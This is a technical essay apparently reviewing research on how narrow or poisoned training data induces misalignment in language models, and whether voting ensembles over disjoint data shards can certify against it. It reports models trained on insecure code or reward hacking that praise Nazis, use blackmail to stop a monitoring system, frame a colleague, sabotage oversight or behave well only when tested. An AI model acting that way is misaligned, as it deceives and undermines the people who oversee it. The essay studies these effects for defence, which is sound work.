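Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow training data having broad effects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, praising Nazi ideology and declaring that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, a judge model rated 20 percent of its answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

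Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code requested for educational purposes does give misaligned answers if the question mentions an educational purpose.

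The size of the effect also depends on which questions the model is asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original study found that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on its eight selected questions, but 6 percent on a longer list of 48.

Emergent misalignment shows that a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and an objective could spread in the same way. Emergent misalignment is not quite an objective in our sense, though. Betley and colleagues call it "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and it's hard to name a single outcome that praise for Nazis and bad medical advice both promote.

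*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to hand over insecure code without a warning, so strengthening the villain is an easy way for fine-tuning to fit the new examples. This also brings out the villain's views on other subjects. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that responds to quotes from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

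Nadaf found a similar structure in a model with 14 billion parameters before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, although the model then failed to learn the narrow task as well. Adding it to the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4 percent of answers misaligned. These results come from one model, but they suggest that the disposition is partly present before training on the harmful data. It still counts as data-induced because it stays inactive without those data.

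### Data that look harmless

Narang and colleagues recount another experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on bird names and found that it behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The researchers had initially overlooked that the names were archaic, whereas the insecure code was visibly bad.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with dry, factually defensible, right-leaning answers. The model's answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, also moved to the right. Fine-tuning on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved the model's answers to the left. Its answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed.

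They also asked the models eight open questions of the form "What do you think about" some group of people. The original GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer. The model with right-leaning economics training did so 28 percent of the time, and one trained on 100 answers about music from a conservative fan of country music did so 51 percent of the time. Ideology can't explain all of this, because the right-leaning economics model's extremity score also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that invited extreme left-wing views, about as high as its score on the right-wing prompts. Fine-tuning may also have made it more likely to say extreme things in general.

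Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business techniques and on dealing with hostile agents, noticed that this made the model less honest, and left that training out of the next version. Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to trick with instructions hidden in the text it reads, and Mowshowitz suspects that the missing training is the reason. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because they differ in other ways too.

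Ye and colleagues searched for such data automatically and collected 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. Every one of them made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Many also worked on larger models and other model families. In 63 percent of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets correctly identified a behaviour that the data would induce, when guessing would have given 50 percent. A leading language model was right in 86 percent. People therefore can't rely on reading the data to find datasets with these effects. The collection can't show how often ordinary data have such effects, since Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that do.

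### Subliminal learning

Sometimes training data gives a model a preference that people can't find by reading the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers kept only the plain numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the "student", on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Numbers from a teacher without the instructions had no such effect. Cloud and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning.

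Misalignment can also pass from teacher to student in this way. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. About 10 percent of the student's answers were still misaligned, roughly ten times as many as in the control groups. When the teacher instead wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct and harmless solutions, about 8 percent of the student's answers were misaligned.

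A student picked up its teacher's preference if both started from the same model, and generally didn't otherwise. The one exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably share their initial parameters.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains this, and for a student that minimises squared error the argument is short. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher acquires its trait by a small change $\Delta$ to them. Let $A$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some input respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $A\Delta$. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by $\eta A^{\top}\!A\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

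$$\Delta^{\top}(\eta A^{\top}\!A\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert A\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction unless the overlap is exactly zero, which is rare. This holds for any input, even a list of numbers. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters, because the same matrix no longer describes both.

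*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training a small set of added parameters while the original ones stay fixed. If that is right, the training procedure matters even more than the other experiments suggest. But Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small handwritten-digit classifier, so LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

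Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same base model can all pick up the same hidden signal if their shards contain it. Members that started from different random parameters probably would not.

### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones to find out how much bad data causes misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, but insecure code had to make up 75 percent to have the same effect. A pattern of activity inside the model associated with villains was already stronger at 5 percent bad data, when the answers still looked fine.

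Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar test in four domains. They report clear effects on moral alignment only when more than 75 percent of the data were wrong, and none for code. But their conclusion describes a dramatic drop in safety at 10 percent, so the paper does little to settle the threshold.

The threshold again depends on the inputs. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4 percent even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3 percent with 20 percent insecure code, and some misalignment remained with 5 percent insecure code.

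Training a misaligned model further on good data has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues brought their model's misalignment score close to zero with only about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models could still be misaligned on code-like prompts after training on 10,000 helpful conversations.

Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples, so we can't tell from their results whether the share of bad examples matters or their number. For simple backdoors, the number mattered rather than the share. If the share matters here, splitting the data at random won't help, because each shard will have about the same share of bad examples as the full dataset.

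### Objectives that come from the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and training reinforces the ones that pass a check. Reward hacking means passing the check without doing the task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code, and its instructions included hints about these tricks.

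As the model learned to cheat, it became misaligned in other situations. One test gave it an opportunity to use blackmail to stop its operators from installing a monitoring system. Another let it frame a colleague so that the company would give the AI a bigger role. Taking such an opportunity looks much more like pursuing an objective than giving bad advice does. Misalignment did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Adding an instruction that cheating was acceptable also largely prevented the increase, although the model still cheated.

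The results vary between studies. When Wang and colleagues had a model learn to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned. None of these behaviors requires a harmful document in the training data. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that an imperfect reward and enough optimization can produce reward hacking in a model that otherwise behaves well.

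### Five cases with 20 shards

The number of ensemble members that acquire an objective depends on where the objective comes from. For example, an ensemble might have 20 members, all fine-tuned from one base model, each on its own shard of the data.

Suppose first that the objective comes from a single vendor's data. If the developer keeps each vendor's data together in one shard, at most one member acquires the objective, though that member may acquire it more strongly than a single model trained on everything would. For example, if the developer splits 6,000 examples into 20 shards of 300, a vendor that supplies 300 examples contributes 5 percent of the whole but could fill an entire shard. If the developer instead scatters the examples at random, each shard gets about 15 of the vendor's examples. Then either no member acquires the objective or most do, depending on whether 15 examples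 in 300 are enough to teach it.

A theme that runs through the whole collection, such as self-preservation in human writing, can reach all 20 members. The resulting objective is still data-induced, because a model trained without any of the documents that carry the theme would lack it, but $S$ is a large part of the data. Variety may even make the problem worse. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects, broad misalignment increased by more than the separate effects and the added variety could explain.

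A model may acquire some objectives only by training on two documents together. For example, suppose one document describes how an assistant called Heron always favours a certain bank, and another states that the model is Heron. A single model trained on both might start to favour the bank. If the documents are in different shards, no member trains on both, so none acquires the objective. A random split has a 1 in 20 chance of putting them in the same shard, in which case one member may acquire it. Splitting also prevents members from making useful connections between documents in different shards.

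Jose and Stastny report a real combination of this kind, although its parts came from different stages of training. They trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, and the model adopted those views when it later learned to reward hack.

The opposite problem arises when either of two subsets is enough by itself. Suppose two vendors both supply sales pitches for the same phone. Removing one vendor's data from a single model's training set leaves the objective in place, and removing both vendors' data eliminates it. The same is true of a backdoor that has more poisoned documents than it needs. In the ensemble, two members acquire the objective if the vendors' data are in different shards, and one does if they share a shard. With eleven such vendors in eleven shards, a majority of the members would acquire it, even though a single model would still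 acquire it after any ten of the vendors were removed. The ensemble makes the cause easier to find, because each member reflects only its own shard.

Finally, the objective may come from something the developer didn't divide among the members. If the base model already has the objective, all 20 members start with it. No subset of the divided data induces it, so a certificate for those data doesn't protect against it. If the objective comes from a reward that all the members share, anywhere from 0 to 20 members could learn it, since some of Jose and Stastny's runs never learned to cheat. But the reward would push all the members toward the same objective, and nearly every run cheated when the model had first read documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable.

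The base model can also make members vulnerable to ordinary data. Wang and colleagues studied a version of GPT-4o without safety training that sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't mentioned it. Fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made it do this more often. If 20 members started from such a model, training each on a different harmless shard could make the behavior more frequent in all of them.

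## The argument from bounded votes to bounded objectives

A certificate covers one answer, but certificates for many answers can together rule out an objective. In the shopping assistant example, suppose the assistant is an ensemble of 20 members and the phone maker's web pages are in three of the shards. If the winning answer leads by at least seven votes on every request for gift ideas in a test set, the ensemble gives the same answers to those requests as it would have if the developer had never used the pages. Any tendency to favour the phone in those answers must then come from something other than the phone maker's pages.

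### The conditional result

Let $S$ be a subset of the training data $D$ that touches at most $t$ members, and let $X$ be a set of inputs. Suppose that on every input in $X$, the vote margin of the ensemble trained on $D$ is at least $2t+1$. Removing $S$ changes the training data of at most $t$ members, and each of them can narrow the lead by at most two votes. The winner still leads by at least one vote, so

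$$f_{D \setminus S}(x) = f_D(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

So far this is the theorem of Levine and Feizi, with a count of touched members instead of examples. The step to objectives is short. An objective's rate $R$ is an average over the answers on $X$, so it is the same with and without $S$. For $S$ to induce the objective, the rate would have to reach the threshold $\tau$ with $S$ and stay below it without $S$, which is impossible if the two rates are equal. $\square$

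As with a single certificate, the developer doesn't need to know which data are bad, or even what objective they might cause.

A weaker version allows some close votes. If the margin is too small on a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, removing $S$ can change the rate by at most $\varepsilon$, because each answer's score lies between 0 and 1. If the votes are clear on 950 of 1,000 gift requests, the phone maker's pages can raise the rate by at most 5 percentage points. This limits how often the objective can show in the answers, but the other 50 requests might include the most expensive purchases.

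An argument that a deployed system is safe from such objectives needs six premises:

1. The objective depends on a limited part of the data that the developer divided.
2. That part touches few members.
3. The untouched members favour acceptable outputs.
4. They agree strongly enough to produce a clear lead.
5. Guarantees for single steps carry over to a long task.
6. Nothing recombines the members after training.

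### Faults that all members share

Members usually share an architecture and a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), in addition to a base model and the themes that run through the whole collection. If any of these gives all 20 members a bad objective, the certificate guarantees that changing a small part of the data won't change their bad answer.

Today's language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

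Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express this as a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues use the formula

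$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.56, the three models are worth about 1.4 independent judges. In forecasting, the overlap is larger still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

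These companies probably train on much of the same public text, so the figures don't show how alike members trained on disjoint shards would be. Changing the random seed, which Levine and Feizi do to make members' mistakes less alike, may not help much with language models. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their seeds, and the judges' errors still had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Mixing stronger and weaker models worked better. Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83.

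Correlated errors do not invalidate a certificate, because the proof doesn't depend on members erring independently. Margins are larger when members tend to give the same answer. By the formula above, 500 members with an error correlation of 0.39 would be equivalent to fewer than three independent voters, yet their unanimous answer would still be certified against 249 touched members. A shared base model therefore makes certificates stronger, but it also adds to the faults that they don't cover.

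Members might even develop the same fault from different data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Each copy gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 percent of questions on other subjects. Haseeb and Tahir then ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another, by how strongly they pushed each copy towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five of every copy. In a test with only nine prompts, replacing the output of the top five heads with that of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 42 to 11 percent in the sports copy, 51 to 13 percent in the finance copy and 39 to 23 percent in the medical copy.

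If three vendors supplied these datasets, each vendor's data would affect one member, but all three members might go wrong in a similar way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In its experiments, a model behaved worse the more closely a prompt resembled its harmful training data, and the paper found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. If that is right, the three members would mostly go wrong on different questions, and the others could outvote them. The disagreement is unresolved, but an ensemble is at risk only if its members give the same bad answer to the same question. That is more likely for a yes-or-no decision than for free text, where bad answers worded differently split the vote.

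So the argument covers objectives that come from a vendor, a website or a batch of documents, but not those that come from the base model or from human writing in general. A developer can extend it to the pretraining data by dividing that data too and training every ensemble member from scratch.

### How many members the data touch

Random assignment spreads even a modest number of documents over most of the shards, so $t$ is small only if the developer keeps each source's data together. Narang and colleagues explicitly assume that the developer knows which source supplied each example, as when contracted vendors deliver the data. They don't count poisoned examples, because a hostile vendor can corrupt everything it delivers.

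The developer can't tell from the votes whether one company is selling data under several names, so they have to estimate $t$ from contracts, ownership records and similar evidence.

The developer doesn't have to settle on one value. A vote of 15 to 5 has a margin of 10, so it withstands any subset that touches at most four members. The system can report this limit with the answer, and someone who suspects that six vendors are working together will know not to rely on the answer. Ghitu and Wicker sketch such a display for an assistant that makes bank transfers, with weakly certified details marked in red so that the user checks them before the transfer is made.

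### What the untouched members vote for

The conditional result preserves whatever answer the rest of the data would have produced, and that answer may be bad. Strong agreement is weaker evidence of a good answer than it would be if the models made independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Unanimous answers were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for unanimous answers from nine independent voters of the same accuracy. Kohli included many items on which the annotators disagreed, which may have made the models look worse than they would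 on clearer questions.

A majority vote can also reject a correct answer from a minority of its members, since agreement measures how much support an answer has, not whether it is correct (Narang and colleagues). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

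Ordinary testing is more useful for checking this premise than for finding hidden poison. If a vote in a test is certified, the ensemble would have given the same answer without the suspect data, so the test measures what the ensemble learned from the rest of the data. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that the judges share. A developer could do the same with the ensemble's members, although this would find only the faults that the chosen examples bring out.

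### The deciding vote

Even if most untouched members favour the acceptable answer, their lead may be too small to win the vote or to certify the result. Suppose there are two possible answers, and three of 20 members are touched and all vote for the bad one. The acceptable answer wins 11 to 9 if 11 of the 17 untouched members vote for it. But a certificate against three touched members requires a margin of at least seven votes, so 14 of the 17 must vote for it.

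When the vote would otherwise be tied, one member with an objective can decide the outcome. For example, the 20 members might be choosing between the vendor's phone and a rival, with ties going to the rival. If they split 10 to 10 without the vendor's pages, the ensemble recommends the rival. Adding the pages switches one member to the vendor's phone, which then wins 11 to 9.

On a truly balanced question, we can treat each of the other 19 votes as an independent coin toss. The twentieth vote then decides the result if exactly ten of the others favour the phone, which has the probability

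$$\binom{19}{10}\Big/2^{19} \approx 0.18.$$

A member with 5 percent of the votes thus decides 18 percent of such questions. If that member would otherwise have voted for each phone half the time, the vendor gains about 88 recommendations per thousand. Three members that always vote for the phone decide 52 percent of them. These figures are probably too high for real ensembles, whose members tend to agree and so tie less often.

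When both phones are equally good, this tilt does the customer little harm. But a vote can also be close because many members get the answer wrong. If half of them fail to detect that a command will delete the only backup, one member's vote can do serious damage.

The system can calculate the margin before it acts, so the developer can have it act only if the margin is at least $2t+1$ and otherwise abstain or ask a person. With 20 members and $t=1$, the system acts on a vote of 12 to 8 and asks a person if the vote is 11 to 9 or 10 to 10. Every answer it gives by itself is then the one a plain vote would have produced without the suspect data.

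The suspect data can still affect which questions the person gets. If the rival would have won 12 to 8, switching one vote to the vendor's phone makes it 11 to 9, and the system asks the person. If the vendor's phone would have led 11 to 9, the same switch makes it 12 to 8, and the system recommends the phone without asking. On the coin-toss questions, an ensemble with one member that always votes for the vendor's phone recommends it 32 percent of the time and the rival 18 percent. If that member tossed a coin too, both figures would be 25 percent.

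Raising the cut-off doesn't solve this, because one vote can still determine whether a question passes, wherever the cut-off is set. However, an answer with a margin of at least $4t+1$ would have passed the original check even without the suspect data. For those answers, the developer can certify both the answer and the decision to give it.

Asking a person may also be impractical if close votes are common. In Ghitu and Wicker's experiments with 20-member ensembles, the first token of an answer failed the check for one changed example on 5 to 14 percent of prompts, depending on the model. It failed the check for three changed examples on 17 to 34 percent of prompts, and for nine on 54 to 90 percent. A chatbot can't ask a person about the first word of its answers that often. An agent might be able to ask if it needed permission only for a few irreversible actions.

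### Long tasks

If every step of a long task passes the check, the certificates for the steps combine to cover the whole task, as they do for the tokens of a text, provided that the same action always has the same effect. The suspect data affect the same ensemble members at every step, so the bound doesn't weaken as the task gets longer.

However, the argument fails if even one step is uncertified. Suppose an agent with 20 members has to free up space on a company's server and first chooses between two folders, "archive" and "current". Without a certain vendor's data, the members would split 10 to 10, and the tie would go to "archive". With the data, one member switches and "current" wins by 11 to 9. In each of the next nine steps, the members vote unanimously to delete a large file.

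Each of those nine votes is certified against up to nine touched members, and all nine certificates are correct. Once in the "current" folder, the agent would have deleted the same files even without the vendor's data. But without that data it would never have opened the folder, and the files would still exist. A certificate for a late step applies only to the situation the agent is already in, so it doesn't rule out that the suspect data led the agent there.

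Long tasks therefore need a very high pass rate per step. If each step passes with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, every step of a 100-step task passes only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, every step passes 90 percent of the time in a 100-step task and 37 percent of the time in a 1,000-step task.

The simplest remedy is to let a person decide each step that fails. The agent may still take a different path than it would have without the suspect data, but a person will have chosen the step where the two paths diverge, and the certificates for later steps start from that choice. This works only if the person understands the choice, and they may not if all they see is two folder names and a request for quick approval.

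Another remedy is to accept that the agent's path may change and calculate how bad the result could be, as Wu and colleagues do for games and simulated driving. This requires listing all the possible paths, which nobody can do on a real server. The members could also vote once on a complete plan, so that one certificate covers every step, but slightly different plans would split the vote, and an agent with a fixed plan couldn't react to surprises.

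### Training one model on the ensemble's answers

This argument assumes that the members stay separate. Running 20 models for every answer is expensive, so a developer may prefer distillation, which means training a single new model, the student, on the ensemble's answers and using it in the ensemble's place. Whether the student keeps the guarantee depends on how the developer builds its training set.

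Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the prompts. The student's training set is

$$T = \{(x_1, f_D(x_1)), \dots, (x_m, f_D(x_m))\}.$$

Suppose that the developer chose the prompts without using $S$ and that every answer has a margin of at least $2t+1$. Then $T$ is the same with and without $S$. If the student's training is deterministic and starts from a model that $S$ has not affected, the student has the same parameters in both cases. $S$ therefore has no influence on the student for any input, even one on which the ensemble would have split 10 to 10, which is a stronger guarantee than the ensemble offers.

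The guarantee is also easy to lose. The student is a single model, so nothing limits how much one altered training example can change it, and a single uncertified answer therefore voids the guarantee. If 99.9 percent of the answers to 10,000 prompts are certified, about ten are not.

Dropping those ten doesn't fully solve the problem, because the suspect data also influence which prompts pass. The developer would have to set a cut-off and confirm that no prompt's margin is within $2t$ votes of it, so that removing $S$ couldn't move any prompt across it. With thousands of prompts, the margins will rarely all be that far from the cut-off.

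If the answers are text, they have to be identical token for token. Certifying that they contain no harmful phrase isn't enough, because Cloud and colleagues' student model learned to prefer owls from lists of numbers.

The prompts matter as much as the answers. Suppose the phone maker supplies 300 prompts, each from a customer whose needs its phone happens to fit best. The members correctly and unanimously recommend the phone each time. A student trained on these 300 answers may learn to recommend the phone to everyone. No vote was close, but removing the phone maker's data would have removed the prompts that taught the student to do this. Narang and colleagues use the prompts in the sources' own datasets, so their students can't have this guarantee, and the evidence for their method is experimental.

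The best-known method of this kind, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), avoids the problem by using public prompts. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced PATE to protect the people whose records are in the training data, such as hospital patients. PATE trains models called teachers on disjoint shards of the private records. The teachers vote on labels for public examples, and a student model learns from those labels. Only the student is released, so nobody outside can query the teachers or inspect their parameters.

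Papernot and colleagues recognised that in a near tie, the label could reveal how one teacher voted, and therefore something about the records it learned from. They add random noise to each label's vote count before choosing the winner. In their experiments, the noise is typically about 20 votes in size. Changing one record may switch one teacher's vote, but by their theorem this makes any label at most $e^{0.1}$ times as likely, an increase of about 11 percent.

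These small effects add up over all the labels the student receives, although less so when the teachers agree strongly. With 250 teachers and 100 labelled digits, anything the student does is at most $e^{2.04}$, or about 7.7, times as likely with a given record in the data as without it, apart from an added probability of one in 100,000. The student classified 98.0 percent of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.2 percent for a model trained directly on all the private data. For photographs of house numbers, with 1,000 labels, the student reached 90.7 percent, compared with 92.8 percent for direct training, but the factor was about 3,600.

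A factor of 7.7 is a weak limit on an objective, since it would allow a rate of 10 percent to rise to 77 percent. The advantage of noise is that the bound holds even when some votes are close. The teachers' average lead was more than 150 of the 250 votes (60 percent). A lead that size would be enough to certify an answer against 74 touched teachers, but a few votes could still be near ties, and a single near tie among the student's labels would void an exact certificate.

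A later version, described in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018), leaves a question unanswered when the teachers disagree too much. It accepts a label only if its vote count, with noise added, exceeds a threshold. In a test with 150 kinds of printed symbols, roughly 1,300 of 12,000 questions went unanswered. The check needs noise and counts towards the privacy bound because the private records also influence which questions the teachers answer. A developer could use the same method to drop close votes from a student's training set, but it would only limit the suspect data's influence, not prove that there is none.

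### Outputs and inner goals

Even when all six premises hold, the certificate covers only the ensemble's outputs. The member trained on the phone maker's pages may favour the phone on every request and lose every vote. That member then still has the objective, although the ensemble's outputs don't show it. If the developer later runs that member alone to save money, its answers to customers will favour the phone.

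Members can also cast the same vote for different reasons. One may recommend the rival because the rival is the better phone, and another because it has learned to behave well whenever a request looks like a test, but both add one vote to the margin. The villain pattern that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found was already stronger in a model whose answers still looked fine, so counting that model's votes would have shown nothing unusual. If all 20 members had inherited such a disposition from their base model, they could agree on acceptable answers for months. On the first input that brought the disposition out, they might agree just as strongly on a harmful answer, and that answer's certified radius would be as large as any earlier one.

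## Experiments that combine separately trained models to remove an unwanted behaviour

A certificate gives no protection once a harmful behaviour has reached many members, but combining the members may still suppress it. Narang and colleagues test this most directly, with a method they call Multi-Source Consensus Distillation. They fine-tune one teacher on each source's data, starting each from the same base model. The teachers then jointly write a new answer to each prompt in the sources' datasets. The student, a fresh copy of the base model, trains on these answers and replaces the teachers.

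The method assumes that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. Suppose four vendors supply customer-service conversations, and each slips in praise for a different product. If a separate teacher model is trained on each vendor's data, a rule that keeps only what all four teachers support can keep the customer-service behaviour and remove the praise. If all four vendors praised the same product, the rule would keep the praise too.

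### Rules for combining the teachers

The teachers generate each answer together, one token at a time, all continuing from the same text. The minimum rule gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one, as in the copyright-protection method of Vyas and colleagues.

Rescaling can make a word more likely than it was under the base model even if only one teacher favours it. Suppose the base model gives three possible next words probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent. One teacher gives them 5, 92 and 3 percent, and the other gives them 15, 5 and 80 percent. The minimums are 5, 5 and 3 percent, which become about 38, 38 and 23 percent after rescaling. The second word's probability has risen from 30 to about 38 percent, although only the first teacher favoured it.

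The base-relative rule instead looks at what fine-tuning changed. Let $q_0(y)$ be the base model's probability for token $y$, and $\Delta_i(y)$ the amount by which teacher $i$ raised or lowered it. Before rescaling, the token's score is

$$s(y) = \begin{cases} q_0(y) + \min_i \Delta_i(y) & \text{if every teacher raised it,} \\ q_0(y) + \max_i \Delta_i(y) & \text{if every teacher lowered it,} \\ q_0(y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

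If all the teachers move a word's probability in the same direction from the base model's, the rule keeps the smallest of their changes. Otherwise, it uses the base model's probability. In the example, the teachers moved every word's probability in opposite directions, so the result is the base model's 10, 30 and 60 percent. With two teachers, a word's score is the median of three probabilities, the two teachers' and the base model's.

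Both rules require unanimity. The quorum rule relaxes this by giving each token the $q$-th largest of the teachers' probabilities, so that $q$ teachers are enough to support it. The developer has to set $q$ higher than the number of sources that teach any one harm, but no higher than the number that teach the benefit.

It would be simpler to train one model on all the data and penalise it for differing from any of the teachers, but Narang and colleagues prove that this penalty alone only averages the teachers' predictions. If one of two teachers doubles a token's probability and the other leaves it unchanged, the penalised model still raises it by at least 41 percent.

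### Planted prefixes

Narang and colleagues first planted behaviours that are easy to count. They made two datasets of 1,000 answers each, in which every answer ended with a line starting "Joke:", the wanted behaviour. Every answer also began with an unwanted prefix, "Eagle:" in one dataset and "Topaz:" in the other. With the minimum rule and a model with 8 billion parameters, the resulting student ended 94.1 percent of 320 responses with the joke line and never used either prefix. They counted only the "Joke:" marker and did not judge whether the jokes were funny.

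Requiring unanimity blocks a wanted behaviour if one source doesn't teach it. In a version with four sources, Narang and colleagues removed the jokes from one dataset. The minimum rule then produced no jokes in 128 responses, while a quorum of three produced 104 and a student model distilled from that quorum produced 115. A hostile vendor could deliberately block a wanted behaviour in the same way.

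Sources may also teach the same thing in different words. When one source used "Joke:" and the other "Humor:", the minimum rule kept only 5 final markers in 128 responses. Narang and colleagues raised this to 111 by having each teacher draft a few short continuations and counting similar drafts from different teachers as support for each other. This was an easy case because their software reduced each labelled draft to the single word "joke" or "humor" before comparing them.

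### Hidden preferences

The next experiment used subliminal learning, the transfer of a preference through data that seem unrelated to it. Each source combined joke examples with number sequences written by a model told to prefer pandas or eagles. The student, trained with the base-relative rule, kept the joke line in 86.17 percent of its responses. It named pandas in 103 of 2,000 answers, versus 92 for the base model, and eagles slightly less often than the base model did. The total excess preference was 0.55 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

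The student showed no sign of picking up the preferences again from the teachers' text, which was possible because the student and teachers share a base model. Its excess was smaller than the combined teachers' excess of 1.56 points.

Narang and colleagues also applied the base-relative rule to Kimi K2.6, a much larger model. They could reach it only through its provider's interface and couldn't fine-tune it, so they used copies with different instructions as the "teachers", which means the experiment tested the rule but not the training. Each copy named its favourite animal 34 to 41 percentage points more often than the model without those instructions, and the rule reduced the combined excess to 1.5 points.

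A developer with only one source can't compare teachers, but may not need to. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained single models with a penalty, strongest at the start of training, for drifting from the base model. On number sequences, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by 3.0 percentage points, and the penalty cut this rise to 0.2 points. On worked solutions to maths problems, the penalty cut the rise from 3.32 to 0.85 points, and the models improved at maths almost as much as without it. Like the base-relative rule, this method relies on the base model being sound.

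### Bad medical advice

In a more practical test, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to recognise what users want from a voice assistant. All teachers received the same 1,122 examples of this task, along with answers to 7,049 medical prompts. The medical answers were bad for some teachers and good for others. Tested individually, the teachers trained on bad answers gave bad advice in 39 to 46 of 80 responses, those trained on good answers in 2 to 5, and the base model in 1.

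Narang and colleagues then formed groups of four teachers, of which one, two or three were harmful. They compared the consensus rules with two simpler methods. Pooled training fine-tunes one model on all the data. Weight merging averages the changes that fine-tuning made to each teacher's parameters. The following table shows the number of bad answers in 80 medical responses.

| Method | One harmful teacher | Two | Three |
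|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Weight merging | 5 | 19 | 29 |
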